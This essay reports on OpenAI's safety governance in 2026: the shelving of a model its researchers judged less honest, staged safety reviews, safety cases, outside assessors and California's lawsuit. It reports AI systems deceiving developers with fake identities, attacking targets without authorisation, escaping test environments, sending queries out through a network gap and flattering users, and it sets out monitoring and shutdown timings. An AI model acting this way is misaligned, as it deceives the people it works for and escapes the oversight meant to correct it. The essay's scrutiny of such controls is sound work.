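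Other circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI might have found it embarrassing to release a model that its own researchers considered less honest. In April 2025, by contrast, almost nobody outside OpenAI was asking about GPT-4o's personality.

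However, shelving the model was bad for OpenAI's business. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also considered whether OpenAI was only advertising how powerful its models were, and pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. His evidence makes a publicity stunt less likely. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision, but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making it alone.

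He also pointed to a report the UK's AI Security Institute had published the same day. The institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had said were real. If GPT-6 Astra was the predecessor OpenAI used for comparison, then matching it was not a very demanding standard. Comparing each model with the last one catches a sudden decline, but a company that relied on this alone could keep selling models with a serious fault as long as each was no worse than the one before.

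The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press called the decision a delay. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI gave up on that version but said it would build later ones on the same underlying model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195". This is close to the option OpenAI had overlooked with HH, which was to delay the release long enough to find out what was wrong.

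### The review rules of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out its current procedure for frontier models, the most advanced ones, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The procedure divides a model's life into stages, and a model must pass a safety review of both its behaviour and the protections around it before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese, explains what OpenAI relies on at each stage.

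| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their normal work | Alignment, software that blocks dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and organisations | Alignment, blocking software, and investigation afterwards |

Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. In others, OpenAI replays records of work done with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. OpenAI described the alignment check for GPT-6 Astra as "blocking", so a model that fails it should not reach employees.

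Employees then use the model in their own version of ChatGPT, and the company considers what it learns when deciding whether to release the model publicly. This is a larger and more natural trial than a vibe check by a small team. Staff who use a model for weeks might well notice that it praises every idea. But they mostly use it for office work and programming, and few are likely to express delusional beliefs to it, such as that they are a prophet.

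Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety and alignment tests and publishes its evaluation results for the most advanced models in a system card. Outsiders also test the most capable models. OpenAI reviews the alerts that its monitoring software raised while staff were using the model, in case the model's behaviour has changed. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

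An update like HH probably would not have to go through all of this. HH was a new personality for an existing model, while the 2026 procedure is a response to models that can hack, copy data or escape from a test environment, the kind of dangers 日本時事新聞 describes. OpenAI could argue that the review also covers sycophancy, because its Model Spec discourages it and a sycophantic model is therefore not behaving as intended. A reviewer who agreed could stop such an update. But the alignment tests OpenAI describes might not reveal the problem, since a model can respect every security restriction and still tell users whatever they want to hear.

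The clearest protection against another HH is still OpenAI's May 2025 promise to approve behaviour before each launch. It is unclear whether the November 2026 reviews apply to personality updates. OpenAI could settle this by stating that they do, or by naming whoever approves those updates separately.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring documentation of this sort before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard.

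With a safety case, a release waits until someone has shown why it should be safe, whereas in ordinary testing it goes ahead unless someone finds a problem. A safety case for HH might have begun with the claim that the update was no more sycophantic than the version it replaced. OpenAI would have needed evidence for that claim, and it had none. That lack of evidence would have been visible before launch, even if no tester had felt uneasy.

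The GPT-4o launch would also have been different. Staff who had not finished checking their results could have said that the argument for the model's safety was incomplete, without having to persuade anyone that the model was dangerous. That would not have guaranteed a delay, because a leader in a hurry can accept a weak argument, but the weakness would have been recorded in writing under someone's name.

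So far, OpenAI's guidelines concern the training of its most advanced models, where the main fear is a loss of control. According to 日本時事新聞, the company will also stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. Extending this strong rule to personality updates would take much less work than a nuclear safety case, since a page of claims about flattery, emotional reliance and advice to people in crisis would cover most of what went wrong with HH.

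These rules give employees one new right, which is to propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident in which its safeguards failed. If people disagree about disclosure, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This could help a worried employee get a failure on record, but it applies after something has gone wrong and does not let anyone hold back a release while they investigate a doubt.

### Outside assessors and auditors

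Four outside organisations are now examining OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. They are METR and Apollo Research, which tested GPT-4o only after its release, and Goodfire and Transluce, which study how AI models work and behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, includes protocols for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Talking to employees could be especially useful, because an assessor who had talked to the Model Behavior team in April 2025 might have heard about the Slack channel on sycophancy before HH reached the public.

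The assessors' level of access is uncertain. Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

OpenAI is also due to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed with the White House to meet this deadline and to form internal safety teams by the same date. The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to check against.

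An auditor could still answer some questions that outsiders cannot. An auditor doesn't need to judge a chatbot's personality to ask for records of who approved each personality update, what the testers wrote and whether anyone followed it up. Those records would show whether OpenAI has kept its promise about hands-on testing. But a voluntary agreement gives the auditor no obvious power to stop a launch, and the standards may cover only the gravest risks, as the Preparedness Framework does.

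Concerns about influence on users may be returning to OpenAI's formal rules. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework just before HH. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. This framework covers harmful manipulation as well as hacking, dangerous weapons and loss of control. But manipulation suggests a deliberate or large-scale effort to change what people do or believe, so a chatbot that flatters people because of a training mistake would fit the category awkwardly.

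### California's complaint

In November 2026, while OpenAI was publishing these rules, California sued it for allegedly breaking its earlier internal policies. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mostly concerns the July security breach and how OpenAI tested its experimental models. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the breach that its models had already escaped their test environment. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

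California makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and they do not concern GPT-4o, but they bear on whether OpenAI now acts on warnings. The state has not yet said whether OpenAI "ignored" the signs or "missed" them. If nobody looked at the signs, OpenAI needed better monitoring, but if someone saw them and decided to carry on, the company had the same problem in July 2026 as it had with HH, with much more dangerous models.

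OpenAI's response to a later incident was better. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to OpenAI, monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added barriers. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

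This is good evidence that an automated warning can now stop work at OpenAI, at least when the company is already on alert. It does not address California's allegation about the weeks before July. The timings also suggest that detection was quick and that most of the delay came after a person had started looking, and a 35-second switch does not shorten the time people take to decide to use it.

California also alleges that OpenAI has obstructed its investigation. According to the state, the company admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, it is a reason to be careful about promises that only OpenAI can check. The state is asking for civil penalties and an injunction that could require OpenAI to change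 how it tests and monitors its models. An injunction would be binding, unlike the promises of May 2025 and the review rules of November 2026, but a case about hacking would be unlikely to produce one that covered a chatbot's personality.
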